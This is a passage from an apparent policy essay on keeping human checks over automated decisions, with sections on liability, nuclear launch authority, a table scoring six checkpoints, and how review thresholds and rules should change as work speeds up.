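Liability and insurance can give a firm its own reason to want a human check, if victims can prove their case and somebody can pay. Gans favours liability because it makes firms consider possible harm before anyone knows whether it will happen. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out charges imposed after a disaster, partly because the threat of them may not be credible. Liability seems better suited to a wrong prescription, where courts can find the victim and an insurer can pay, than to a flaw that disables half the country's banks.

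Applying the same rule to all competitors stops any of them from gaining by skipping the check. But the rule can still burden some companies more than others. If renewing permission costs every company $1 million a year, it adds ten cents a case for a company with ten million cases and $10 for one with 100,000. The large company may then defend the rule because it keeps small rivals out. Fees that rise with sales would remove most of that advantage.

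Foreign rivals are harder to include. Diamond and Mirrlees advise taxing imported consumer goods at the same rate as domestic ones and leaving imported inputs untaxed. Checkpoints that followed this rule would miss the $20 engineering designs in the earlier example, because manufacturers buy them as inputs. The country could instead require the check when someone applies to build from the design. The building can't move abroad, so the $5 applies equally to foreign and domestic designs. This works for bridges and power stations, but not for software that a customer downloads.

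When the rivals are states, only an agreement between them can apply the same rule to all.

### A human decision to use nuclear weapons

Such agreements have begun with nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records an understanding on human control of these weapons. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from the campaign group Encode, reports that American defence legislation for 2025 made human judgment over their use national policy, while allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

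In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent insisted that competition over AI wouldn't affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

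States are much less willing to bind themselves. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions. The nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, and no nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that American diplomats objected to a companion resolution on military AI because they feared it would lead to centralised global control of the technology.

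*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, calls an AI that launches weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow", though governments have not formally committed to renouncing one. In June a Senate committee approved a draft law that would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the draft left out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

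The work that comes before the decision may matter more. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains how AI could change the way early-warning systems process, verify and present information about a possible attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Even if it never misses an attack, 99% of its alarms are false. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, 91% of alarms are still false, but the officers on duty hear them so rarely that they may believe the next one. A president who sees only the system's conclusion then has very little reason to use their authority to refuse.

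To give the president a reason to doubt a false warning, the rules would have to cover the warning systems too, for example by requiring a second warning from sensors that don't share the first system's software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for turning the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

States may also have a motive to remove the person. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat is easier to believe if nobody can lose their nerve and call it off. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might find that attractive, even if it strongly dislikes the risk of an accident.

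### Do uncontested checks protect anyone?

The nuclear example suggests an objection to placing oversight where few will fight it. Governments may find a check easy to accept because it stops nothing they want to do, and if so, the requirements that survive will protect little.

The table tests this by scoring six checkpoints from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are judgments, not measurements, and they assume the person at each checkpoint does the job properly.

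| Checkpoint | Growth cost | Harm prevented | Pressure for removal | What would change the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can take over the electricity grid in an emergency | 1 | 4 | 1 | Harm prevented falls to 2 if failures spread faster than people can act |
| A judge decides every criminal sentence | 1 | 3 | 2 | Harm prevented falls to 1 if judges nearly always accept a program's recommendation |
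| A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons | 1 | 5 | 2 | Pressure rises to 4 if a rival automates its response |
| A person approves payments above $10 million | 2 | 3 | 3 | Growth cost and pressure rise to 4 if AI agents often pay one another such sums |
| A doctor decides insurance denials | 1 | 3 | 4 | Pressure falls to 2 if wrong denials cost insurers more than they save |
| Every long-haul lorry has a driver | 4 | 2 | 5 | Harm prevented rises to 4 if driverless lorries crash more than people do |

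On these scores, the objection does not hold as a general rule. The checks on the grid, sentencing and nuclear weapons prevent serious harm and face little pressure. The driver requirement probably prevents less harm than any of them and faces the most pressure, because it costs so much. Its harm score relies on the safety record of driverless cars, but lorries have no comparable record yet.

The objection is strongest for insurance denials. Insurers lose money on every denial a doctor overturns, so they contest the doctor's review because it works. By contrast, nobody profits from a blackout or an accidental nuclear war. A check can therefore be useful and uncontested when the people it restrains would also suffer from the harm it prevents.

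A law requiring a check can matter even when a company would suffer from a failure too, because the company may not lose enough to keep the check voluntarily. In the earlier example of a grid control room, the operators cost $4.5 million a year, and the grid sells about $12 million of electricity a day. A day-long blackout that stopped half of its customers' production would cost them about $300 million. If the operators prevent one such blackout every ten years, they are worth $30 million a year to customers but only $1.2 million a year to the company, less than they cost.

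Without a legal requirement, the company would dismiss the people who do the checks. But this would save it only $3.3 million a year, less than 0.1% of its $4.4 billion in sales, which is hardly worth a long fight with a regulator. A legal requirement is most promising where a firm would drop the check if it could but would gain too little to campaign against the rule.

Large payments come close to being a place where few will fight human oversight. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes on a $10 million payment, the review costs $10 in wages. An hour's delay costs another $46 in interest at 4% a year. A bank with 1,000 such payments a day spends about $56,000 a day on the check, so it breaks even if the check prevents one $10 million theft every six months. Banks would keep much of this check even if it weren't required, although a bank competing for customers who want instant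 payment might not.

When a company profits from the harm, a government has to make the harm unprofitable as well as require human oversight. Suppose an insurer saves $1,000 on each claim it wrongly denies, and auditors catch one in five of these denials. A penalty of just over $5,000 for each one they catch would remove the gain, and the insurer would have less reason to rush the doctors who review its claims.

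The scores for sentencing and nuclear weapons are more fragile than they look. Few people would campaign to let software decide a sentence, because it might save a court $100 of a judge's time. But oversight can weaken without a campaign. If a judge with a long list of cases starts accepting the sentence the program suggests, harm prevented falls from 3 to 1 with no change in the law.

### When a cheap check becomes expensive

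A requirement that few people mind today may meet resistance as the work around it speeds up. If the number of payments above $10 million grows 20% a year, the bank with 1,000 a day will have about 38,000 a day after 20 years. It could keep its reviewers' workload steady by checking only the largest 1,000. But if the number of payments above a given amount falls by about two-thirds each time that amount doubles, which is plausible for large sums, the threshold for review would have risen to about $110 million, and a $100 million theft would go unchecked.

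Any formula for the threshold forces a choice between more reviewers and larger unchecked payments. The law could instead set a required level of protection, such as a maximum yearly loss, and let a regulator choose between approvals, audits and automated tests to achieve it. The regulator would need published figures on how often each check catches problems, and the authority to tighten checks as well as relax them.

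Expiry dates are a risky way to force a review, because opponents can end a rule just by delaying its renewal. But a rule with no review date may outlast its purpose, as the requirement for firemen on diesel locomotives did. It is safer to set a fixed review date and keep the old rule in force until a replacement takes effect. Firms could apply for a lighter check at any time by showing that it protects people as well as the current one does. Gans similarly argues for regulation that responds to new information.

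How quickly a firm can gather such evidence depends on how many cases it handles. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors happen in fewer than one case in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious error. A large pharmacy chain might collect that many in a week, while Utah's pilot, at its pace up to September, would take more than 35 years. A firm that wants to stop using human reviewers therefore has a reason to share its records with others, which would also help the regulator.

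For nuclear weapons no such record can exist, so a trial period could never justify removing the person. Perry World House gives one reason to think an agreement could keep up with the technology, because armed forces adopt AI slowly and the systems covered by rules written now would change over years rather than months. People's skills may erode faster than the systems change. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would also have the Pentagon assess whether using AI is eroding essential military skills. An officer who has never read raw sensor data without AI can still launch or refuse to, but can't tell which is right.
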